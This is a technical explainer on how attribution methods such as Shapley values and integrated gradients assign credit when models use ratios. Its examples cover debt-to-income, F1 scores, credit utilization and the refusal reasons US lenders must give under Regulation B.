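Lenders often calculate the ratio before the data go into the model. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) builds scorecards from a Kaggle credit dataset that has one column for debt ratio and another for monthly income. Dangxing Chen's *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) uses credit data with the same two columns.

If the model outputs the ratio and takes it as its only input, the ratio has no other input to interact with. The applicant gets a single attribution, 1.5 − 10.01 = −8.51, which equals the removal effect. The ratio's attribution also equals its removal effect if the ratio enters a larger model through a term of its own.

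The explanation no longer shows how much of the −8.51 comes from debt and how much from income. Only an applicant who knows the formula can work out that paying off debt and earning more would both lower the ratio. A single ratio can also hide the signs of its parts. BDC's *Return on equity ratio (ROE)*, a guide from Canada's development bank, gives the example of a company with a loss of $100,000 and equity of −$1,000,000. Its return on equity is +10%, so a model that received only the ratio could not distinguish the company from a modestly profitable one.

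A different problem arises when income is also a separate feature, as in the Kaggle data. Suppose a fitted credit score is −income − 40 × ratio. The negative weight on income looks odd, but a regression can produce one when two features overlap this much. Compare an applicant who owes 15 and earns 10 with a reference person who owes 15 and earns 20. Their ratios are 1.5 and 0.75, and their scores are −70 and −50. The attributions are +10 for income and −30 for the ratio, and both are sign-consistent because the model is additive in its two inputs. But the two people have the same debt, so the whole gap of −20 comes from the applicant's lower income, and yet the attribution to income is positive. Resetting income to 20 while the ratio stays at 1.5 describes someone whose debt has also doubled, from 15 to 30.

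Dividing first is one of many data-preparation choices that change an explanation without changing the prediction. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested two others, grouping ages into ranges and merging race categories. For one person in an income dataset, grouping age into 12 equal ranges moved it from the most important feature to the fifth, with the same model and SHAP explainer. They warn that a lender could use such choices to hide its reliance on a protected feature. If income were the sensitive feature, a precomputed ratio could hide reliance on it in the same way, although they did not test ratios.

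### How analysts divide a change in a ratio metric

Company analysts need to explain why ratios such as cost per click or conversion rate move. *Adtributor* (Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool built for this at Microsoft. The tool divides a change in cost per click among advertisers, each of which contributes both revenue and clicks. For each advertiser, it uses the actual figures, keeps all the others at their forecasts, and records how far the overall ratio moves. These first-entry effects do not add up to the actual change, so the tool rescales them to total 100%.

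In their worked example, revenue falls from a forecast of 100 to 90 and clicks rise from 500 to 580, so cost per click drops from 0.2 to 0.155. The last two columns below are recalculated from the same figures. A positive percentage means the advertiser helped lower the cost per click.

| Advertiser | Revenue | Clicks | Adtributor | Shapley value | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 → 10 | 100 → 20 | 125% | 108% | 93% |
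| A2 | 0 → 0 | 200 → 360 | 106% | 118% | 132% |
| A3 | 40 → 70 | 100 → 100 | −131% | −127% | −115% |
| A4 | 10 → 10 | 100 → 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The signs all match, but the rankings differ. Bhagwan and colleagues conclude that A1 pulled the ratio down more than A2 did, whereas Shapley values and removal effects both rank A2 first.

First-entry effects are also more prone to sign flips than Shapley values. For the firm's profit and equity, the rule starts from −0.8 and −0.3 and rescales them to −0.51 and −0.19. The first-entry effect of equity is −0.3 however large the loss, because it is calculated with the reference firm's profit. So with a profitable reference, equity would get the wrong sign at every loss-making firm with more equity than the reference, not only at those with small losses.

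Zhou, Jiang and colleagues use Shapley values or integrated gradients instead, and divide the change by group and by numerator and denominator at the same time. They put their attributions into five existing tools for finding the causes of anomalies, and all five scored better on a set of 135 real cases from a video service. One of the tools, a descendant of Adtributor, improved only slightly, from 0.104 to 0.120 on a 0-to-1 score for finding the right causes. *Holistic Cube Analysis* (2023) also applies integrated gradients, under the older name Aumann-Shapley, to divide a change in a ratio among regions.

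Their main illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44.5% of the men who applied were admitted but only 30.4% of the women. With the men as the reference, department A accounts for −6.8 points of the 14.2-point gap, the largest share of any department. But department A admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male ones. Its share is negative because it had a high admission rate and few female applicants. The sign is arithmetically correct, because giving the women the men's figures for department A would raise their overall rate by about 8 points. But a reader could easily take it as evidence that the department discriminated against women, which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues warn against.

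Another option is to fix the order in which the parts change. For revenue, *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) formalises a common industry practice in which the price changes first and the number of units sold second. Units then get their removal effect, price gets its first-entry effect, and the two add up exactly to the change in revenue. For the firm, putting profit first gives −0.8 for profit and +0.1 for equity. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues argue that when causes have a known order, Shapley values average over orders that could not have happened.

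Mason and Jayadev split changes in the debt ratio year by year. In the standard equation for public debt, which they adapt to households, the change in the ratio $b$ over a year is

$$\Delta b = \text{borrowing net of interest payments} + \frac{i - g - \pi}{1 + g + \pi}\, b,$$

where borrowing is measured relative to income, $i$ is the interest rate, $g$ is real growth and $\pi$ is inflation. The second term is the effect of interest and income growth on debt that already exists. Adding up the years follows the route that debt and income actually took. Mason and Jayadev find that US households borrowed less between 1980 and 2000 than in the two decades before, and that higher interest rates and lower inflation account for the whole rise in their debt ratio.

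A fixed order needs a good reason behind it. For one firm in two successive years, there is a case for putting profit first, because a loss reduces retained earnings, which are part of equity. There is no similar reason for choosing an order when comparing two different firms, and putting equity first would give −0.3 for equity and −0.4 for profit.

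## The F1 score: less credit for recall as recall and the score rise

An attribution can have the right sign and still move in the wrong direction. This happens with the F1 score, a common measure of how well a classifier finds the cases it is looking for. Suppose a bank's fraud detector flags 100 payments, 30 of them fraudulent, and misses another 70 fraudulent payments. Its precision $P$, the fraction of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 0.3. Its recall $R$, the fraction of fraudulent payments that it flags, is also 0.3. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

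$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

which here is 0.3. The bank then makes the detector less strict, so that it flags 300 payments and catches 90 of the 100 frauds. Precision is still 0.3, recall is now 0.9, and F1 has risen to 0.45.

Now treat F1 as a model with precision and recall as its two features, and take a baseline of zero for both, where F1 counts as 0:

| | Recall 0.3 | Recall 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
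| F1 score | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients: recall | 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Integrated gradients: precision | 0.15 | 0.3375 |
| Baseline Shapley: recall | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Baseline Shapley: precision | 0.15 | 0.225 |

Only recall has changed, and the score has gone up, but integrated gradients give recall less credit than before, while the credit for precision more than doubles. Apart from the factor of 2, the function is a counterexample that *Can I Trust the Explanations?* takes from the economics of cost sharing. In that field, *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) compared ways to divide a joint cost among the people who cause it.

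None of these attributions is sign-inconsistent. Resetting recall to zero would lower F1 to zero in both cases, so its removal effect is positive, as is its attribution. A problem arises when someone compares the two explanations and concludes that recall now contributes 0.0375 less.

### The path each method follows

Integrated gradients depend on the slope along the straight line from baseline to input. For recall the slope is

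$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial R} = \frac{2P^2}{(P+R)^2} = \frac{2}{(1 + R/P)^2},$$

which depends only on the ratio of recall to precision. That ratio is the same everywhere on a straight line from the origin, so the slope is constant along the line. With both features at 0.3 it is 0.5, and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. With recall at 0.9 it is 0.125, and 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125. Recall has tripled, but the slope has fallen to a quarter.

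With precision fixed, recall's credit rises until recall equals precision, then falls. When precision is 0.3, raising recall from 0.1 to 0.9 increases F1 from 0.15 to 0.45, but recall's credit is 0.1125 at both values.

Baseline Shapley values follow the edges of the rectangle between baseline and input, as *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) illustrates. One route raises recall while precision is still 0, so F1 stays at 0. The other raises precision first, and raising recall then takes F1 from 0 to its final value. Recall's credit is the average of these two changes, which is half of F1. When the input's recall goes from 0.3 to 0.9, the second route still passes through the old input, F1 rises by another 0.15 after that point, and recall gets half of the increase. The straight line of integrated gradients changes direction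 and no longer passes through the old input.

The Shapley routes, however, pass through an impossible combination, a precision of 0.3 with a recall of 0. A classifier with any precision above 0 has flagged some fraud correctly, so its recall is also above 0. Chen and Gao raise the same objection for models of option prices. Between August and November 2008 the S&P 500 index fell from about 1270 to 756 while expected volatility rose from about 0.23 to 0.81. To divide the effect between the two, baseline Shapley uses the model's output at a high index with high volatility and at a low index with low volatility. The training data contain neither combination, and the straight line stays closer to the data.

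### Two guarantees for monotone models

A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature never lowers the output, whatever the other features are. F1 is monotone in both precision and recall. For such a feature and a single baseline, an attribution method might offer either of two guarantees:

- *Non-negativity*: the feature never gets a negative attribution when its value is at or above the baseline.
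- *Demand monotonicity*: raising the feature, with everything else fixed, never lowers its attribution.

The name "demand monotonicity" comes from cost sharing, where the features are customers, their values are the quantities they demand, and the output is the total cost. Without this property, a customer could cut their bill by ordering more.

Both methods guarantee non-negativity. For Shapley values, each step that involves feature $i$ changes the output by

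$$f(x_i;\, \text{others}) - f(x'_i;\, \text{others}),$$

where the other features have the same values in both terms. If $x_i \ge x'_i$ and the model is monotone in feature $i$, the difference cannot be negative, and neither can an average of such differences. For integrated gradients, the attribution is $x_i - x'_i$ times an average slope. The first factor is at least zero, and so is the slope at every point of the line. The other features can be above or below their baselines.

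Demand monotonicity holds for baseline Shapley because raising $x_i$ can only raise the first term of each difference and doesn't change the second. The argument fails for integrated gradients because raising $x_i$ also moves the line, and the slope may be lower along the new line.

Demand monotonicity implies non-negativity, because a feature's attribution is zero at its baseline value and never falls as the feature rises from there. The F1 score shows that the reverse does not hold.

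In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use a form of non-negativity as an axiom for models in which no feature lowers the output as it moves from baseline to input. They report that, for smooth models, a method satisfies this axiom, completeness and two other standard axioms exactly when it averages over paths on which no feature moves back toward its baseline value. Integrated gradients use one such path, and Shapley values use one for each order of the features.

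### Why integrated gradients cannot have both properties

The fall in recall's credit is a tradeoff for another property of integrated gradients. When the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients give every unit the same credit, whichever feature it belongs to. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of the cube of $x_1 + x_2$ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients split it 180 to 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

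Friedman and Moulin proved that no method can have both this equal price per unit and demand monotonicity if it also handles sums of cost functions term by term and charges nothing to customers who do not affect the cost. Choosing between the two methods therefore means choosing whether to give up the equal price or demand monotonicity.

Chen and Gao prove that integrated gradients satisfy demand monotonicity if the model's slope in the feature never decreases as the feature rises, because the slope at each point on the new line is then at least as large as at the matching point on the old one. F1 fails this condition because recall has diminishing returns. The condition holds for the effect of a stock's price on the value of a call option, which is the right to buy the stock at a fixed price.

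They also show that the failure can occur in an ordinary model. A bond that pays 100 in 30 years is worth $100e^{-30r}$ today at an interest rate of $r$, so a higher rate always lowers its price. Against a baseline with a zero rate and a zero payment, their formula gives the rate an attribution of −29.8 at 6%, where the bond is worth 16.5. At 12% the bond is worth only 2.7, but the attribution is less negative, at −24.3. Baseline Shapley correctly becomes more negative, going from −41.7 to −48.6.

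The practical difference may often be small. Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo found no very large differences between the methods in their limited simulations. They recommend baseline Shapley because integrated gradients need a smooth model and so do not work with decision trees.

### A test that baseline Shapley fails

Some features should always count for more than others. In credit scoring, a payment more than two months late is worse than one that is one to two months late. A model has *strong pairwise monotonicity* if an extra unit of the more serious feature always raises the output at least as much as an extra unit of the less serious one. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* proposes that attributions for such a model should follow the same order per unit of change from the baseline.

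Chen's example is $\ln(1 + 10x_1 + 9x_2)$, where $x_1$ counts the longer delays. For someone with four long delays and one short one, and a baseline of zero, the attributions are:

| | Long delays (4) | Short delays (1) | Per long delay | Per short delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 2.66 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Baseline Shapley gives a short delay almost twice as much credit as a long one. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens. When the single short delay enters first, it gets all the credit for the steep part, but the four long delays always split their credit. Integrated gradients raise both counts together, so their credit per delay keeps the model's ratio of 10 to 9. Chen proves that integrated gradients pass this test for every differentiable model with strong pairwise monotonicity.

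This makes integrated gradients useful for finding faults in a model. Chen trained an ordinary neural network on the Kaggle credit data and explained its prediction for one borrower. Integrated gradients gave more credit to each late payment of 60 to 89 days than to each one of 90 days or more. That cannot happen in a model that ranks the two correctly everywhere, so the network must rank them incorrectly somewhere. Baseline Shapley showed a similar pattern, but it can do so even when the model's ranking is correct everywhere.

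Neither method reliably detected a second fault. Adding one more delay of 30 to 59 days lowered the same borrower's predicted risk of default by 0.015, when it should have raised the risk. The baseline Shapley attribution to those delays rose anyway. The integrated gradients attribution fell, but it can also fall in a monotone model, as the F1 score shows. Chen concludes that building a model to be monotone is better than relying on explanations to detect that it isn't.

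### Whether demand monotonicity matters

Chen also questions whether attributions need demand monotonicity at all. An attribution averages over the change from the baseline to the input, whereas demand monotonicity compares the input with a second input that the calculation doesn't use.

The supporting example is a capped risk score, $\min(0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2,\ 0.3)$. At (1, 1) the natural split is 0.2 and 0.1. At (2, 2) the score is still 0.3, but Chen suggests that each feature should now get 0.15, because a large enough value of the second would reach the cap without the first. The first feature's credit would therefore fall from 0.2 to 0.15. But moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) changes both features, and demand monotonicity only concerns a change in one. Both standard methods also still give 0.2 and 0.1 at (2, 2), not an equal split.

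The F1 score is a better example for Chen's view. Because the slope is constant along the line, integrated gradients credit recall with its value times its current slope. With recall at 0.9 and precision at 0.3, the slope is 0.125 for recall and 1.125 for precision. So the low credit for recall does indicate that precision is now holding the score back. Someone deciding what to improve next would still do better to look at the slopes directly.

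Chen recommends using the earlier input as the baseline for anyone who wants to know what an improvement achieved. With the old detector as the baseline, both methods credit recall with +0.15 and precision with 0. Non-negativity is enough here because it ensures that a rise in recall never gets negative credit, even if precision has changed too.

Later papers mostly keep demand monotonicity as a requirement. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) extends it to groups of features, and *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) extends it to words, which have no slopes. Chen and Guo used FinBERT, a language model that scores the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence reporting "strong" earnings scored 0.94, and the same sentence with "stable" scored 0.87. Baseline Shapley gave 0.95 to "strong" and 0.57 to "stable", which is the order that demand monotonicity guarantees. It doesn't guarantee the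 size of the gap, which was 0.38 here even though the sentence scores differed by only 0.07. Most of the credit that "stable" lost went to "earnings", which rose from 0.05 to 0.34.

### Why non-negativity fails with background data

The guarantee of a non-negative attribution depends on the feature being at or above its single baseline value. When the baselines are rows of background data, the feature's value is usually above some of them and below others. Explanations of credit decisions often use background data. For example, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) compares each declined applicant in a simulation with 50 applicants who narrowly passed, and averages the baseline Shapley values.

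The F1 score can then produce a true sign flip. One example is a detector with a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 0.6, compared with two others, one with both figures at 0.9 and one with both at 0.1. The first detector's recall is above the other two's average of 0.5.

| Background detector (precision, recall) | First-entry effect of recall | Removal effect of recall | Attribution to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
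| (0.9, 0.9) | −0.180 | −0.009 | −0.094 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | +0.071 | +0.071 | +0.071 |
| Average | −0.054 | +0.031 | −0.011 |

Each row has the right sign, but a recall of 0.6 instead of 0.9 lowers F1 far more at a precision of 0.9 than at this detector's precision of 0.1. Averaging integrated gradients over the two rows also gives about −0.01. Non-negativity would still hold if the detector's recall were at least as high as every background detector's.

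Shapley values still satisfy demand monotonicity after averaging, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out. If raising recall doesn't lower its attribution against any single row, it cannot lower the average. But demand monotonicity no longer implies non-negativity, because the attribution no longer has to be zero at any particular value of recall. Here the attribution rises with recall and reaches zero at a recall of about 0.66, well above the average of 0.5, much as the attribution to debt did in the debt-to-income example.

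Conditional SHAP can also violate demand monotonicity. In Sundararajan and Najmi's additive model $100x + y$, with $x$ at 1, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 lowers $y$'s attribution from about +16.1 to the −7.9 given earlier.

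## Loan refusals: balance, credit limit and utilization

When a US lender refuses a loan, it must tell the applicant why, and lenders often use attributions to choose the reasons. A wrong sign is only one way those reasons can mislead.

### What the lender must say

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes and interprets it. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify a refused applicant in writing. The notice must contain either the specific reasons or a statement of the applicant's right to ask for them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

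The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored and must include every principal one. It says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant may therefore learn which factor mattered but not whether its value was too high or too low.

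Under the interpretation, the lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average among either applicants who were at or slightly above the passing score or all applicants. The lender then names the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

Both comparisons assume that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional points-based scorecard. Such a scorecard is an additive model, so the shortfall on a factor is the size of its SHAP value against the same comparison group. A model with interactions has no separate factor scores, so the lender needs another way to divide the total. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that lenders typically rank features with SHAP or LIME and put the top ones in the letter. LIME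 fits a simple model to the lender's model's outputs for inputs near the applicant's and uses the simple model's weights as scores.

These rules remain in place after recent changes. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises two sets of amendments from April and May 2026, which concern discrimination claims, discouraging statements, special-purpose credit programmes and data on small-business lending. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau also withdrew two circulars in May 2025, one on refusal reasons from complex algorithms and one on the sample forms. Withdrawing this guidance did not remove the requirement it explained.

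### A 15-point gap reported as +225 and −210

Utilization is the balance on a credit card or other revolving account divided by its credit limit. Take an applicant who owes $9,000 on a limit of $10,000, and a reference person who owes $1,500 on a limit of $2,000. If the model's output is utilization itself, the four outputs are:

| | Limit $2,000 (reference) | Limit $10,000 (actual) |
|---|---|---|
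| Balance $1,500 (reference) | 75% | 15% |
| Balance $9,000 (actual) | 450% | 90% |

Switching the balance raises utilization by 375 percentage points if done first and by 75 if done second, an average of +225. Switching the limit lowers utilization by 60 points if done first and by 360 if done second, an average of −210. The two attributions add up to the actual gap of 15 points.

Both signs are correct, because a larger balance raises utilization and a larger limit lowers it. Cutting the balance to the reference person's $1,500 would lower utilization by 75 points, though someone who reads "+225 for balance" could reasonably expect a drop of 225 points. A drop that large is impossible, since utilization is only 90%. Paying off $1,500 of the balance would be enough to match the reference person's utilization.

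The attributions are this large partly because the calculation includes a borrower who owes $9,000 on a limit of $2,000. A second model that caps utilization at 100% would give the same output for every borrower who stays within their limit, but its attributions would be +50 for balance and −35 for limit. The attributions differ only because the models' outputs differ for the borrower who owes $9,000, whom the lender will probably never see.

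Avoiding that borrower does not solve the problem. On the straight line that integrated gradients follows, utilization stays between 75% and 90%, yet the attributions are about +151 percentage points for balance and −136 for limit. The applicant has six times the reference person's balance and five times their limit, so any method that reports the two separately is likely to show two large effects that nearly cancel.

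### Treating the three fields as one block

Credit data often have separate columns for balance, limit and utilization. Mixing two people's values can produce an inconsistent record, such as a balance of $9,000, a limit of $2,000 and a utilization of 75%, so Sudjianto and Burakov treat the three fields as one block and always replace them together. In the example, the block's attribution is +15, which is the whole gap.

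The block also prevents a problem with measuring how much information each field adds. Any two of the three fields determine the third, so each adds nothing once the other two are known, even when the applicant's use of credit is highly informative.

Grouping the fields makes the reason for a refusal vaguer. The lender can't tell from a large attribution for "revolving credit" whether to write that the balance is too high, the limit too low or the utilization too high. The lender also can't generally get the block's attribution by adding up ordinary SHAP values for its fields. Grouping protects only against contradictions within a block. Sudjianto and Burakov did not check whether combinations of different people's blocks were plausible.

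### One applicant, two leading reasons

Sudjianto and Burakov tested their approach on simulated credit files, where they knew each applicant's true risk. Three hidden factors (financial stress, credit maturity and credit seeking) generate six blocks of data, and a formula turns these into a probability of default. They ran the simulation five times with 300,000 files each. In each run, they trained a gradient-boosted tree model on 100,000 files and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants.

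They then explained 400 refusals per run, choosing the 50 narrow passers for each comparison in two ways: at random, or by similarity, measured by how often the model's trees sorted the passer's and the applicant's files into the same final group. One refused applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 limit. The attributions below are in log odds of default, so a positive number counts against the applicant:

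| Block | Against random narrow passers | Against similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| File age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Credit seeking | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Switching from the random group to the similar group changes the leading reason from delinquency to revolving credit, and also changes the sign for revolving credit. The applicant stands out from the random group for late payments, because that group also had an average utilization of 53% but only 54% of its members had any delinquency. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency, and their average utilization was 27%, so there the applicant stands out for heavy borrowing.

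Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large, but switching the comparison group changed the leading block for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the comparison group fixed, changed it for only about 7%. The choice of comparison group mattered far more than the model's errors, and Regulation B leaves much of that choice to the lender.

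### A file age effect that reverses

When this applicant is compared with the random group, file age is the second-largest reason for refusal, at +0.40. Their oldest account is more than 24 years old, which most people would expect to help.

The cause is an interaction that Sudjianto and Burakov built into the simulation. The log odds of default include

$$0.6\,\tau + 2.6\,u - 3.4\,\tau u,$$

where $u$ is utilization and $\tau$ is close to 1 for files younger than about four years and close to 0 for older ones. Having a young file instead of an old one changes the log odds by $0.6 - 3.4u$. It therefore raises risk when utilization is below about 18% and lowers it above that. At 53%, the applicant's old file does count against them in this formula, so the plus sign is correct. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that they designed the effect and that it is not evidence about real borrowers.

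The same interaction can produce a wrong sign. Against a single reference person with values $\tau_r$ and $u_r$, the attribution to file age is

$$\phi_{\text{age}} = (\tau - \tau_r)\left(0.6 - 3.4\,\frac{u + u_r}{2}\right).$$

As with any product, the attribution uses the average of the two people's utilization, while the removal effect uses only the applicant's. For example, an applicant has a new file ($\tau = 1$) and a utilization of 10%, and the reference person has an old file ($\tau_r = 0$) and a utilization of 50%. The attribution is 0.6 − 3.4 × 0.3 = −0.42, but the removal effect is 0.6 − 3.4 × 0.1 = +0.26. The short credit history raises this applicant's risk, but a lender that lists only adverse attributions would leave it out of the letter.

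### Measuring what a block adds

Sudjianto and Burakov also study a measure that needs no comparison group of accepted applicants. Traditional scorecards use a *weight of evidence*, which shows how much more common a category is among defaulters than among other borrowers. Each category has one value for everyone. The conditional version depends on the rest of the applicant's file:

$$W_j(x) = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{default} \mid x) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{default} \mid x_{-j}),$$

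where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $x_{-j}$ is the file without block $j$. If the risk is 10% for people who match the applicant on everything except revolving credit, and 20% once the revolving block is known, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4. That is a factor of 2.25, and the evidence is ln 2.25 = 0.81.

For the applicant at 53% utilization, the true values are +1.05 for revolving credit and +2.01 for delinquency. Learning the revolving block multiplies the odds of default by almost three, so the −0.07 against random narrow passers doesn't mean that this borrowing is harmless. But conditional evidence is not a refusal reason either, because it measures information about default, whereas the letter has to explain the lender's score. It also isn't additive, since for refused applicants the blocks' values sum on average to only a little over half of the total evidence.

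Lenders cannot observe the true values, so Sudjianto and Burakov compared three ways to estimate them:

- *Direct*: train one model with the block and another without it, both on actual defaults, and subtract their log odds.
- *Projection*: train the second model to predict the first model's probabilities instead of actual defaults.
- *Leaf-local*: count how often the applicant's category occurs among defaulters and non-defaulters with similar files, with similarity again based on decision trees.

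The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error of each, next to the spread of the true values across applicants. The last three columns use a coarser target because the leaf-local method and ordinary weight of evidence work with categories.

| Block | Spread of true values | Direct | Projection | Spread, by category | Leaf-local (best version) | Ordinary weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
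| Revolving credit | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Delinquency | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| File age | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Credit seeking | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Instalment debt | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Public record | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Projection was more accurate than the direct method for every block. When the true evidence was above 0.25 in absolute value, projection got the sign right at least 96% of the time. For file age, ordinary weight of evidence got the sign right in only 28% of such cases, because a single value per category cannot capture an effect that reverses. For instalment debt, the direct and leaf-local estimates were less accurate than assuming zero for everyone.

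These results depend on a full model that was very close to the truth. Projection copies that model's probabilities, and Sudjianto and Burakov did not test it with a badly specified model. Real lenders also see repayment only on loans they granted. In the simulation, using only accounts that an earlier policy had approved raised the true evidence for refused applicants, the people who need an explanation, by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency.

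They then used real data from FICO, the credit-scoring company, on home equity lines of credit (HELOCs). After cleaning, the dataset had 9,443 records, about half of them with a payment at least 90 days late. They set a cutoff that approved half of the applicants and compared each refused applicant with 30 who had narrowly passed. Delinquency was the leading reason for 39% of refusals, and revolving credit for 32%.

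The direct and projection estimates agreed fairly well for those two blocks, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, but the correlation for instalment debt was only 0.35. Nobody knows the true evidence in these data, and both estimates use the same full model, so even the high correlations don't prove that either estimate is accurate.

### Comparing with accepted neighbours

A minus sign can be hard to interpret even when it is arithmetically correct. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, give the example of a refused applicant whose first feature has a negative attribution when the background data are the whole training set. The sign means only that the applicant's value compares well with typical values, though it makes the feature look "protective" against refusal. The applicant cannot tell from it whether changing that feature would help.

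Their remedy is to use accepted applicants who are close to the refused one as the background data. In the example, both features then count against the applicant, and the one that had seemed protective counts more, because the model's output is most sensitive to it near this applicant. They also advise raising a feature if its average among the accepted neighbours is higher than the applicant's value, and lowering it otherwise.

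Albini and colleagues tested this on the HELOC data, a set of Lending Club loans and a wine-quality dataset. They simulated people who changed only their top few adverse features, in the suggested directions, until the model accepted them. On all three datasets, using 100 accepted neighbours as the background data led to smaller changes more often than using the usual background data. The test does not show how much each part of the remedy contributed, because the neighbour method also tailored the directions to each applicant, while its competitors used one direction per feature for everyone.

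When features interact, the added direction can be harmful. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 0.95, and an applicant owes 20 and earns 20 (in thousands). One accepted neighbour owes 30 and earns 40, and another owes 11 and earns 12. The attribution to debt is −0.375 against the first and +0.6 against the second, an average of +0.11. Income averages +0.05, so debt is the leading adverse factor. But the neighbours' average debt is 20.5, slightly above the applicant's, so the advice is to borrow more.

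More debt would raise the ratio. The attribution to debt is sign-inconsistent here, since debt's removal effect is −0.025, and the added direction turns that error into bad advice. Such cases are rarer when the neighbours are closer to the applicant, because debt and income then vary less within the group.

### Reasons that cannot reverse a refusal

An attribution can have the right sign without helping the applicant get the loan. An applicant's risk score may be three points over the lender's limit, with a recent missed payment accounting for two of those points. The missed payment is a reason for the refusal, but the lender would have refused even without it.

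Cheon and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure occurs. Their *responsiveness score* for a feature is the fraction of possible changes to that feature alone that would reverse the refusal. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be accepted with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores ⅔. The guarantor feature scores 1 because adding a guarantor would reverse the refusal, and age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. The calculation allows for unavoidable side effects, such as getting older while building a longer account history.

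They converted the features of three credit datasets into discrete categories, so that they could check every possible change, and trained several models on each. For every refused applicant, they listed the four features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest. The results on the HELOC data were:

| Share of refused applicants | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one feature could reverse the refusal | 41.0% | 25.3% |
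| Only changing two or more could | 36.8% | 21.6% |
| No possible change could | 22.2% | 53.1% |
| SHAP named no feature that could reverse it alone | 77.3% | 82.3% |
| LIME named no feature that could reverse it alone | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The headline failure rates of 77.3% and 92.7% are for logistic regression, and much of the failure was unavoidable. For 59% of the refused applicants, no single change would have worked, so no list of features could have passed the test. Among the other 41%, SHAP identified at least one change that would have worked for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. With XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, SHAP did so for about 70%.

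These failures can be explained without wrong signs. Logistic regression is additive in log odds, so attributions of the log odds cannot be sign-inconsistent. Attributions rank features by how much they contribute to a gap, but the top feature may be impossible to change, or its contribution may be too small to close the gap alone. Leaving out features that nobody can change reduced SHAP's failure rate only from 77.3% to 70.3%.

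Failure rates also vary widely between datasets. With logistic regression, SHAP failed for every refused applicant in a small German credit dataset and for 46.8% in the much larger Kaggle credit dataset.

Cheon and colleagues propose listing features by responsiveness instead. Every feature on such a list can reverse the refusal, but only because the list leaves out features that can't. The list would be empty for 59% of the refused applicants in the logistic regression test. A lender could send it separately, but it could not replace the reasons Regulation B requires, because a lender may not omit a principal reason just because the applicant can't do anything about it.

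Naming a responsive feature may not be enough unless the lender also gives the direction and size of the change needed. In a version of the Kaggle data with continuous values, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a utilization of 99% whom an XGBoost model would accept at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan by changing income alone, but only by earning at least 581 less. A letter that gave "income" as the reason would comply with the rules, which don't require lenders to explain how a factor counted, but almost anyone who received it would try to earn more.

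## Class probabilities in a neural network

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes usually ends with a ratio. Its last layer gives each class a score, also called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}.$$

All classes share a denominator, so evidence for one class lowers the probabilities of the others even when their own scores stay the same.

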